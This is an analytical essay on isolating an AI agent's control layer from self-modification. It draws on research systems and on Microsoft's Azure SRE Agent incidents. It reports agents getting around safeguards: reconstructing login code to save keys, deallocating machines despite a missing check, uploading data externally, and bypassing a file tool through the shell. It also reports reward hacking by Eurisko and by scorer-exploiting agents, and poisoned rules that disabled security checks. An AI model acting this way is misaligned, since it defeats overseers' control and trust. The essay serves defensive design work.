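Search doesn't help if the tools rest on different assumptions. If one tool returns local time and another requires universal time, an agent can combine two validated tools and reproduce the date-library bug. Menzo and colleagues propose that each scientific tool come with a machine-readable contract stating its units and conventions, so software can detect mismatches. They know of no such shared system for physics agents.

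The library could also grow while the agent works. An L3M agent, for example, turns steps it keeps repeating into a new program. This gives the agent back some freedom to choose its method, although it led to only one more completed task in the Terminal-Bench test. It doesn't help when the missing operation needs a permission the agent lacks.

For code repair, the builder could add a general template that replaces any passage in a file with new text. The agent could then make the time-zone conversion, or any other repair, even if nobody had foreseen the need for it. But the new text can be any program the agent can write, and the next test run will execute it. The template therefore allows free-form code again, and the builder has to rely on the sandbox to contain it.

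## Keeping the control layer out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own code needs a sandbox, but the sandbox gives little protection if the agent can edit its settings. The case for a separate control layer rests on a short argument:

1. An agent can change whatever it can write and have run.
2. A control that the agent can change does not bind it.
3. So controls must sit where the agent cannot write.

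### Does the argument hold?

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, although timing matters. If the repository agent's harness reads its permissions from a file in the project folder, editing that file has no effect until the harness reads it again. If the harness loads its rules only at start-up, they hold for the current session but perhaps not for the next.

The premise also leaves out ways to defeat a control without writing to it. The agent might stop the program that enforces a rule, get the same effect through another tool, or perform the control's function itself. Microsoft describes such a case in its account of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. During an early test, the agent's temporary access key for GitHub expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved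 the new keys for later use, all without changing the harness's code.

One objection to premise 2 is that a control can work even if the agent could change it. Such a control may well lower U, the average number of unauthorized effects per run, because agents follow many of the rules they are given, and an agent repairing a date library has little reason to look for its permissions file. But it can't cap the damage in a bad run, because a planted instruction that makes the agent misbehave can also make it remove the control first.

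A builder could also let the agent alter a control and detect the change afterwards, for example by comparing the file with a hash stored elsewhere. As with a pinned template, this works only if the agent cannot change the hash, so part of the control layer must still be out of the agent's reach.

The conclusion holds if "cannot write" also means that the agent cannot stop or bypass a control or, for secrets, read it. Even then, a control's location is only part of what makes it work. Microsoft had instructed its agent to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to deallocate the machines, and the approval policy didn't cover the path it used. Moving the policy further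 from the agent would not have prevented this. Microsoft had to cover that path and make approval depend on the missing evidence.

### What belongs outside

Shah and Kathrotia set four safety boundaries for harnesses that rewrite themselves. Besides their rule that a modified harness can't gain more access than its parent had, they keep grading scripts, test suites and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox. They treat saved memories, learned rules and generated plugins as untrusted input. They also require automated tests for the harness's own error handling. Credentials don't appear among these boundaries, and budgets appear only as limits on tokens. With both added, five things belong outside the agent's reach:

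| Item | Harm if the agent controls it | Access the agent can safely have |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It gives itself more authority | Reading them, to plan its work |
| Credentials | It leaks them or uses them elsewhere | Having another program use them on its behalf |
| Grading | It raises its score without doing better work | Submitting work and seeing a public score |
| Logs | It hides what it did | Reading past entries |
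| Budgets | It runs or spends without limit | Reading the balance |

Write protection is enough for permissions and budgets. Credentials and hidden tests must also be unreadable by the agent. A copied key works as well as the original, and an agent that has read the hidden tests can write a program that passes only those tests.

The harness must write the log entries itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of commercial coding tools in which agents could modify or delete their own local logs. In L3M, only the harness writes the log, and it records each action before starting it. If the process stops halfway, the log may lack the result, but it still shows what the agent was about to do.

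Grading the repository agent is awkward because editing tests is part of its job. The builder therefore needs a second copy of the tests that the agent can't modify, and someone other than the agent has to decide when an edited test enters that copy.

Memory can't be moved out of the agent's reach, because the agent has to write its own notes. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording where each note came from, but they note that these records mainly help detect tampering, not prevent it. Permissions therefore have to limit what an agent with bad notes can do.

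Some dangerous changes fall outside all five items. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write lasting rules that disabled security checks in later work, such as the check that a website's certificate is genuine. Such a rule belongs to the editable part of the harness and doesn't give the agent new permissions or change its grade, but it makes what the agent produces less secure.

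### The reference monitor

Operating systems faced the same problem long before agents existed. In 1972, the security researcher James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply Anderson's three criteria to agents:

- Nothing can bypass the monitor.
- Nothing it controls can tamper with it.
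- People can verify that it works. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) expresses this as a mechanism small or well structured enough to evaluate.

Li and colleagues point out that a rule in a prompt meets none of these criteria. The model can ignore the rule, other text can override it, and the harness may drop it when shortening a long history. No one can confirm by inspecting the model that it will always comply.

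Rules in code can also fail if they are in the wrong place. Li and colleagues compared agents with 116 operating-system mechanisms and judged that 65 were missing and only 11 had a full equivalent. In thirteen experiments on the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could use the command shell to make a file write that the file tool had refused. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. Transcripts therefore need protection both as records of what happened and as sources of future instructions.

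These experiments tested whether the agent had an internal boundary, not how often an attack would succeed. Li and colleagues treated sandboxing the whole agent as a separate matter. The shell result shows a gap in the file tool's check, but not that the shell could escape a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a monitor covers every action only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses it. A sandbox can meet this condition by blocking every route except one, so that the monitor can check all actions on that route.

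The monitor also has to see enough of each action to judge it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves guarantees that hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent or the agent only pretends to comply, provided that every effect reaches a monitor that works correctly. For web requests, this means placing the monitor where it can read each request before encryption. Encrypted traffic alone would show which server the agent contacts, but not whether the request reads a page or deletes a project. The guarantees don't cover secrets hidden in content the rules permit.

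Even a monitor that intercepts every event can make bad decisions. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host computer, where every event in either direction passes through it. But whether an action is authorized often depends on where its data came from and what the user intended, which the monitor can only estimate. If it can only allow or refuse actions, it will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* therefore holds changes to files and other state in a staging area and checks them before making them final. Messages to outsiders are harder to handle because they can't be taken back once sent. *Kairos* assumes, but doesn't demonstrate, that its monitor is small and tamper-proof.

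Most harnesses would be too large to verify as a reference monitor. Shah and Kathrotia put production harnesses at tens of thousands of lines, and they cite an audit of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines that handle the model. Relying on the whole harness would therefore mean trusting too much unchecked code. A builder has a better chance of verifying a small control layer that handles only permissions, credentials, grading, logs and budgets.

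### Four kinds of separation

The control layer can be separate from the agent in several ways, which differ mainly in what the two still share:

| Separation | What keeps the agent out | What the two sides still share | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permission | The operating system refuses writes from the agent's account | The operating system and the machine | The agent's account owns the protected file |
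| Process | Each running program has its own memory | The operating system, the machine and often the files | The agent stops the controlling program |
| Virtual machine | The agent's code runs under its own operating system | The physical machine and the software that divides it | That software has a flaw, or a shared folder exposes the controls |
| Separate machine | Only a network connects the two sides | The network and any services both use | The agent obtains a credential that the other side accepts |

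File permissions take little effort to set up and work well if the agent runs under its own account. NemoClaw's default setup lacks this separation, since the agent's account owns the hash that should reveal changes to its configuration.

Running the control layer as a separate process protects its memory but not necessarily its files. Two programs under the same user account can usually open the same files and stop each other, so the separation also needs file permissions. The control layer must also be able to stop the agent. Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier could refer to a wrapper around the running program, so the agent software could report that it had stopped a task when the task was still running.

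Containers provide more isolation than processes but less than virtual machines. A container gives the agent its own view of the files, but it shares the operating system's kernel (the core that controls the hardware) with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that kernel can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel still has to get past the software that separates virtual machines.

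If the control layer runs on a separate machine, the agent can have complete control of its own computer and still lack authority elsewhere. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), an agent sends proposed changes to a broker, and the cloud service rejects any change that arrives without the broker's credentials. Every route for making changes has to apply this rule, because one old administrator key in a settings file would let the agent bypass the broker. Using a separate machine doesn't protect the control layer by itself, since an agent may be able to attack it over the network. OpenAI's agents compromised third-party systems this way in July 2026.

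### How Microsoft moved its harness

Azure SRE Agent originally kept its harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine. Microsoft had taken this layout from coding assistants, where a person is usually watching. It decided that better checks on the same machine wouldn't be enough, because code the agent runs could inspect, modify or stop them.

In the new design, the harness runs in a trusted environment, and each agent's tools and code run in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The two sides communicate through a narrow interface and share no files. Inside the microVM, the agent can still install packages and start programs, but it can't reach the code that issues credentials or applies policy. A boundary outside the microVM blocks all network traffic that Microsoft hasn't allowed.

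This addresses the GitHub incident because the agent can no longer read the harness's login code. It also addresses an incident in which the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images. It uploaded the screenshot to a free online text-recognition service. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have contained customer data. The agent can still attempt such an upload, but the request is blocked.

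Tools inside the microVM still need to log in to outside services. To let them do so without holding credentials, Microsoft uses a proxy, a program that relays their requests. If the repository agent worked this way, it would push a change as follows:

1. Git asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a value that has no use outside the proxy.
2. Git sends the push request with the handle.
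3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

The agent never holds a key that it could save or leak. It can still push bad code to the right branch, because the proxy checks the agent's permission to push but doesn't check the repair itself. Handles alone would not have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork either, because it used the attacker's own key.

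Separation helped less in another incident, because a customer's password or key reached the agent as ordinary data through a permitted tool. The agent came across the secret in a repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the secret in its memory, alongside a reminder that it must not be used. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

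Microsoft's account gives a clear reason for each change but no incident rates from before and after, so it can't show how much safer the new design is. It also describes a gap like the one Li and colleagues found, in which an action blocked through one tool still worked through another channel. Every change to a production system still needs human approval, and deletions remain blocked, while Microsoft develops a way to let low-risk changes proceed without it.

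### Would a different programming language help?

A builder could have two reasons for writing the control layer in a language the agent doesn't normally use, but only one is good.

Expecting the agent not to know a language is a bad reason to write the control layer in it. Current models can write uncommon languages. Lean is far rarer than Python, yet L3M's agents wrote working tools in it during the Terminal-Bench runs. Models may make more mistakes in a rare language, but protection that depends on those mistakes will weaken as models improve. An agent can also delete a file without understanding it.

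The better reason is that a restricted language may have no way to express a forbidden operation. If the language has no command for opening a network connection, a program written in it can't open one. This holds only as far as the interpreter (the software that runs the program) is sound. CaMeL relies on the same assumption about its own restricted interpreter.

### Safe-Tcl's paired interpreters

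Safe-Tcl, a restricted form of the scripting language Tcl, is an early example of such a language. Nathaniel Borenstein and Marshall Rose developed it in the early 1990s so that people could receive small programs by email without giving the sender control of their computers. It ran these programs in a safe interpreter that lacked the commands for opening files, starting other programs and connecting to the network. A separate, trusted interpreter had the full language.

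Tcl later made safe interpreters a standard feature. The trusted interpreter can lend the safe one a specific ability through an alias, a command that the script calls on one side and that runs on the other. If the repository agent wrote a Tcl script to find every call to a certain library, it could read the project's files like this:

1. The script calls an alias for reading files and gives it a path.
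2. The call passes to a procedure in the trusted interpreter.
3. The procedure checks that the path lies inside the project folder and reads the file.
4. The script receives the text but gains no general ability to open files.

A careless alias can undo the protection. If its procedure treats the path as Tcl code instead of plain text, the script can pass in a command and run it with the full language. A flaw in the interpreter is just as serious, because the two interpreters normally run in one process and a memory error in one can expose the other. The script can also run forever without using any forbidden command, so the harness needs a separate limit on computing time.

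### WebAssembly modules

WebAssembly applies a similar idea to compiled code. It is a low-level format that compilers can produce from Rust, C and other languages. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through its imports, the functions that the surrounding program passes to it.

A builder could give the agent a compiler and a WebAssembly runtime instead of a command shell. The agent would write its helper tool in Rust, compile it to a WebAssembly module and run it in the runtime with access to one named folder. If the harness logs each request, a reviewer can also tell from the log which folders the module could have changed. This may be hard to tell from the text of a shell command.

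Some runtimes can also count the instructions a module executes and stop it at a fixed number. Given the same inputs, a module then stops at the same point every time, whereas a time limit may stop it earlier or later depending on how busy the machine is. Either limit can still stop a module between two related file changes and leave the project in an inconsistent state.

As with other builds, compiling Rust can run code, so the builder has to either ban build scripts and macros or sandbox the compiler.

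The runtime can also fail. In March 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, fixed a compiler error that let modules on common x86-64 processors read and write outside their own memory, even though the WebAssembly format has no instruction for doing so. A builder who expects hostile code should therefore also put the runtime inside a virtual machine.

WebAssembly suits the repository agent's small helper tools better than the project the agent maintains. The project's tests may start other programs or load libraries compiled for a particular operating system, and such tests often won't run as WebAssembly modules without changes.

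### One language for the harness and its extensions

Agents extend the L3M harness in Lean, the same language Eisenach and colleagues used to write it. The protection comes mainly from Lean's types, which describe what each piece of code needs and produces. For example, an operation that uses the network needs a network token as an input, and only one module can create such tokens. A program that tries to create its own fails L3M's checks.

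Using one language lets a single type checker examine both the harness and an agent's additions. A person can also learn from a program's type which permissions it requests, without reading the rest of the program.

An agent adds a tool by saving a Lean file, which Eisenach and colleagues call a sealed program. At the agent's next start, the harness makes three checks:

1. The seal. The file must be a single expression without features that could run code while Lean loads it. L3M checks this form first, because a later rejection couldn't undo code that had already run. The program also can't use unsafe functions, create tokens or add unproved assumptions.
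2. The type. The program declares which kinds of effects it uses, and the type checker rejects all others. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails here.
3. The permissions. The harness offers the program as a tool only if the agent already holds tokens for every effect it declares.

For example, an agent could add a program that counts unfinished items marked "TODO" in the source code. It only reads files, so it can run without review. A sealed program can't call a model, start a build or use a command shell. It can create other agents, but those agents go through the same permission check as any others.

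As elsewhere in L3M, the proofs cover only individual checks. They show that an accepted program contains none of the banned forms and directly names only approved components. No proof covers the whole loading process or shows that a malicious file can't affect the computer while Lean loads it. Eisenach and colleagues also have to trust Lean's own kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and several standard programs. Unlike the individual checks, which are small enough to verify, this is far more code than one person could review.

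Types also can't protect a specification that the agent is allowed to rewrite. If an agent edits L3M's own source and breaks a theorem about its permissions, the new version won't build, but it might if the agent also weakens the theorem. Some files therefore have to stay out of the agent's reach, even with one language throughout, and Eisenach and colleagues recommend that someone other than the optimizing agent hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

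### What happened with Eurisko

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began designing in 1976, is an early example of editable control code. It searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields from number theory to war-game fleet design. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that he had stored Eurisko's control procedure as ordinary concepts so that the program could improve it. The procedure chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a heuristic to apply.

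Eurisko's attempts to modify this control code "always resulted in bugs", according to Lenat, who blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Storing the control procedure openly did allow Eurisko to explain what it was doing, identify rules that ran too slowly and detect possible endless loops. But these uses required only read access to the code.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Eurisko gave each concept a value and recorded which heuristic had created it. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic kept rising in value although it did nothing useful. It was finding the most valuable concepts and entering its own name as their creator. The heuristic could do this without changing the scoring procedure because it could write to the records the score depended on.

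A popular account adds that Lenat then had to place some code where Eurisko's heuristics couldn't modify it. This is unconfirmed. Johnson doesn't mention such code, and Lenat describes the control structure as editable, though he may have protected other code or done so later. The bugs and the false credits are good reasons for a protected layer, whether or not he built one.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

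Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a recent system with an explicit line between editable and protected parts. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built it to work on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a quantum computer. A second agent, the meta agent, proposes improvements to the system itself. The two parts contain the following:

| Genome: the agent may propose changes | Kernel: the agent may not write |
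|---|---|
| Prompts for the working agent and the meta agent | Programs that score solutions |
| Tools and skills, with their tests | The rules for accepting changes to the genome |
| A playbook of lessons, each with evidence from past runs | The archive of earlier versions |
| The meta agent's own procedure | Budgets, reward logs and the selection of search strategies |

"Kernel" here means the control layer, not an operating system's kernel. Under Ganesan's rule for separating the kernel from the genome, anything the agent may legitimately want to change belongs in the genome, unless changing it would let the agent alter its own grade.

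When the meta agent proposes an edit, the kernel first checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel-owned file byte-identical. An edit that passes these checks goes on to an acceptance test. Even an altered comment in a kernel-owned file fails the check, so the kernel can reject changes to its own files without analyzing what they do.

An agent-written tool could act with the kernel's authority without changing any kernel files if the kernel loaded the tool into its own process. The Infinity Machine reduces this risk by running agents in sandboxes that contain no kernel files. It also runs each verifier, the program that checks a solution, in a separate sandbox, and it records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report. On a local computer, the agents' sandboxes are containers, which isolate agents less strongly than Microsoft's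 virtual machines.

A protected scorer can also reward the wrong thing. Ganesan reports four cases in which agents exploited lenient scoring, usually within a single round. In the system's autonomous mode, an agent writes the verifier. The kernel adopts it after testing it on known cases and having another agent try to fool it. In one run in this mode, the score pointed in the wrong direction and none of the checks caught the mistake.

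The agent can't change the kernel, but Ganesan added search strategies to it by hand three times, twice after seeing the existing ones fail. This suggests that protecting a layer from the agent may also hold back the agent's improvement.

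## What self-improving agents gain and lose when the control layer is fixed

Ganesan's manual additions to the Infinity Machine don't show how much a protected layer holds an agent back. Measuring that would require running the same system twice, once with a part fixed and once with the agent free to change it. Few experiments do this, and the closest evidence comes from four systems that let an agent rewrite itself within different boundaries.

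*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a coding agent rewrite its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. *Self-Harness*, cited earlier for its regression test, limits the agent to editing one configuration file. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) lets the agent edit its whole repository but runs it through a program that the agent can't edit.

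| System | What the agent may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own prompts, tools and workflow | The archive of versions, the choice of which version to modify next, the diagnosis of failures, the tests |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes and makes changes | The tests, the task data, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of which version to modify next |
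| Self-Harness | One file that configures the harness | The evaluator and the budget |
| SelfSearch | The agent's entire repository | The program that passes messages between model and tools, the model settings, the limits and the records |

In all four, the model's weights also stay fixed, and the agent can't edit the program that produces its reported score. Some other parts are fixed for reasons that have less to do with safety. Hyperagents, for example, uses a fixed rule to choose which version to modify next, mainly so its experiments can isolate the effect of self-modification.

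### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's logs from failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
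3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agent's first version had a command shell and an editor that could only view or replace whole files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best version solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. By then the agent had given itself an editor that could show selected lines and replace short passages. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one.

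On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the agents used o3-mini and improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on a set of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the first version scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. Much of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is probably due to choosing the top scorer from many versions on only 50 tasks, since the highest score in such a comparison partly reflects luck.

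Three runs on Polyglot gave a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search seems fairly repeatable. The SWE-bench result is less certain because even on 200 tasks, the largest set any candidate attempted during the search, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first version. The version developed on Polyglot scored only slightly higher than the first version, with 33.3% compared with 32.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% compared with 35.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

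Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the improver (the agent that makes the changes) is fixed, which reduced the final score by 10 or 11 points. Removing the archive, which the agent can't edit, reduced it by more than twice as much. In this system, then, one of the fixed parts mattered more to the final score than the agent's freedom to improve its own improver.

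The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000. The table also gives only one score for each version, and the 10-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks out of 50.

One part of the boundary was weaker than it looks, because the model that diagnosed failures had access to the benchmark's hidden tests and could have leaked answers to the agent through its advice. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized answers.

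### Opening the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis in step 2 specifically for coding. Hyperagents removes this diagnosis and gives the agent that makes changes its code, its past results and the instruction to modify any part of the codebase, including the code it uses to make changes.

This didn't help with coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% (95% interval 23.1% to 28.0%), while the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

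The results differed on two other kinds of work. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, a formula for training a simulated four-legged robot, and receives a score based on how the trained robot moves. The table shows medians over five runs, with 95% intervals:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
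| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, diagnosis written for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, diagnosis adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, improver fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

A fixed diagnosis greatly reduced performance when its designers had written it for a different kind of task. Once people had adapted it, Hyperagents no longer had a statistically significant advantage. The agent's freedom seems to have replaced human work more than it improved on it.

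The paper-decision scores also overstate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning to format them correctly.

*Hyperagents* runs each method only five times, so its significance tests could easily miss a real difference. If a test compares runs in pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and reaching it requires a one-sided test with all five pairs differing in the predicted direction. The experiments also count rounds rather than compute, and an evolved agent may make more model calls in each round.

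### Opening part of the search itself

One further experiment lets the agent change a part that the others keep fixed, the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Averaged over the same two kinds of work, the scores were:

| Rule for choosing the next version | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, editable by the agent | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
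| Written by people, fixed | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In every run, the agent soon replaced random choice with a known method that balances high-scoring versions against rarely tried ones. The agent closed about 60% of the gap between the random rule and the human-written one. But the editable version started from the random rule, so the experiment can't show whether an agent could improve a good human-written rule.

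In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze improvers only after they had developed on tasks involving paper decisions and robot rewards, then had them build agents that grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best agents reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the original improver was frozen and used instead. When the researchers left the experienced improvers editable and ran them for 200 rounds, the median was 0.640, barely higher than with the frozen ones.

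This result covers only one new task, and part of the improvement again came from getting the format right. But it suggests a useful compromise for the repository agent, whose builder could let it use practice projects to develop a procedure for improving itself, then freeze that procedure before the agent works on a real project.

### Gains from editing one file

Self-Harness has the narrowest boundary of the four systems. It starts with a deliberately minimal harness. The same model that performs the tasks reviews groups of similar failures and proposes small edits to the configuration file. The table shows success rates before and after, from two attempts at each task:

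| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

The experiments used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 100 from SWE-bench and 180 from AppWorld, which tests work across several simulated applications. Many of the successful edits were simple. For example, MiniMax's final harness included instructions for the model to create the required output file early and to change its approach after 50 tool messages.

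Every final harness improved on tasks whose logs were withheld from the proposing model. However, the system also used the results on those tasks to decide which edits to keep, so they aren't an independent measure of the final harness. The smallest gain was GLM-5's on SWE-bench, from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts.

A narrow boundary can leave room for large gains when the original harness is poor. But *Self-Harness* doesn't report how the same models would have done with wider editing rights, so its results can't show how much the narrow boundary limited those gains.

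### Gains with a fixed runtime

SelfSearch lets the agent change far more, but gives it no test scores during the process. In each of ten generations, the agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification, looks for difficulties it had, and edits a copy of itself. The runtime, the program outside the repository that runs the model and its tools, writes the records. Two lines of agents develop in parallel, one looking for missing abilities and the other for better ways to change course after a failure.

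Yang and colleagues then tested the final agent of each line. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the changes, and the cheaper models GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash performed the tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT: start | GPT: final agents | DeepSeek: start | DeepSeek: final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 120 | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
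| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

The average result of the two final agents rose in all six cases, but individual results varied considerably. On Terminal-Bench, one GPT agent solved ten more tasks than the starting agent and the other solved one more. The results come from one search per pair of models, and Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistently the gains appear in independent searches.

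SelfSearch achieved a strong result even though its runtime was fixed. With more generous limits on reasoning and execution, one of its DeepSeek agents solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. That tied with Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison under the same settings. The search had cost $4.03. Nobody ran a version with an editable runtime, which might have done better or worse.

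Some of what the agents built helped only with further self-modification. For example, the GPT agents wrote a tool for reading their own records but never used it on the test tasks. By contrast, they used their tool for viewing selected lines on about 40% of tasks.

### What the comparisons measure

Three of the systems have a version in which the original agent makes every change:

| System and task | Start | Improver fixed | Improver editable |
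|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| SelfSearch with GPT, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

With a fixed improver, the systems kept between none and about three fifths of their gain. The SelfSearch differences are only 4 and 7 successes out of 240. They may be small because newer models can edit code well even with basic tools, or because the starting agents already solved most of the tasks.

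These figures are often the best available evidence of what an agent loses when something is held fixed, but the improver isn't part of the control layer. It doesn't need to set permissions, hold credentials or grade its own work. In the Infinity Machine, the agent may propose changes to the part that contains the corresponding procedure. So the table supports leaving the improver editable, but not the grader or the permissions.

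Only the experiment on choosing the next version let the agent change something that the Infinity Machine protects, and it showed no significant disadvantage to keeping that part fixed. None of the four systems has a version in which the agent can edit its grader. Testing such a version would require a second grader that the agent couldn't access, to check whether higher scores meant better work.

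Unequal budgets make agents' gains harder to interpret. An agent that makes three attempts at each task instead of one may score higher simply because it does more work. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) reviews agents that work with images, screens or robots, and argues that the field still lacks the measurements to test whether a gain comes from self-modification at all. Jiang proposes comparisons at matched budgets.

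### People still change the fixed parts

People can still change a part that the agent can't edit. They adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis to new kinds of work and greatly improved its results. Before the searches they report, Yang and colleagues refined SelfSearch's goals and design guidance over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did. Ganesan's additions to the Infinity Machine followed the same pattern.

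I find this the most persuasive evidence that a fixed layer has a cost.

In each case, somebody noticed that a fixed part was limiting the agent and changed it by hand. Results for the final system alone leave out this work, and an agent running unattended for months wouldn't benefit from it. But keeping these parts fixed mostly adds human work and delay. If the repository agent's search strategy stops working, its maintainer can replace the strategy without giving the agent control of its own grading.

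It's also unclear whether agents could have made these changes themselves. When they could choose their own rule for selecting versions, they rebuilt a standard one and scored lower than with the human rule, though the difference wasn't significant.

### Damage from self-modification

The main results for all four systems measure W, the share of tasks completed, but not U, the number of unauthorized effects. An agent could therefore become less safe without any change in its reported score. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't capture safety, repeated self-modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine could amplify harmful behaviour from one generation to the next. They monitored their agents and found no such behaviour, but those agents worked on programming exercises inside sandboxes.

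Self-modification often broke the agent. Only 51.3% of the new versions in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, and the share was 32.5% when the first agent made every change. A version that can't edit code can't repair itself, so the search depended on a fixed check to discard such versions and on the archive to supply earlier ones.

Hyperagents had subtler failures. In one run, a change meant to correct an overly strict reviewer made it accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The agent noticed the problem in its results, recorded the cause in its notes and tightened the criteria. It could do this because the results came from an evaluator it hadn't changed.

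An agent that also produces its own feedback may not get such a warning. Jiang describes systems without an answer key, in which the agent answers a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this method rewards the mistake, and the next version learns to repeat it. Jiang therefore compares these systems with ones whose goals, feedback and updates all come from outside the agent.

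Attackers can exploit the same persistence. In one case, poisoned training tasks led an agent to write lasting rules against security checks. Isolation alone cannot separate useful writes to the agent's own memory from harmful ones, so the same file could receive both the Hyperagents note about the lenient reviewer and a planted instruction to skip tests.

### When unlimited change prevents learning

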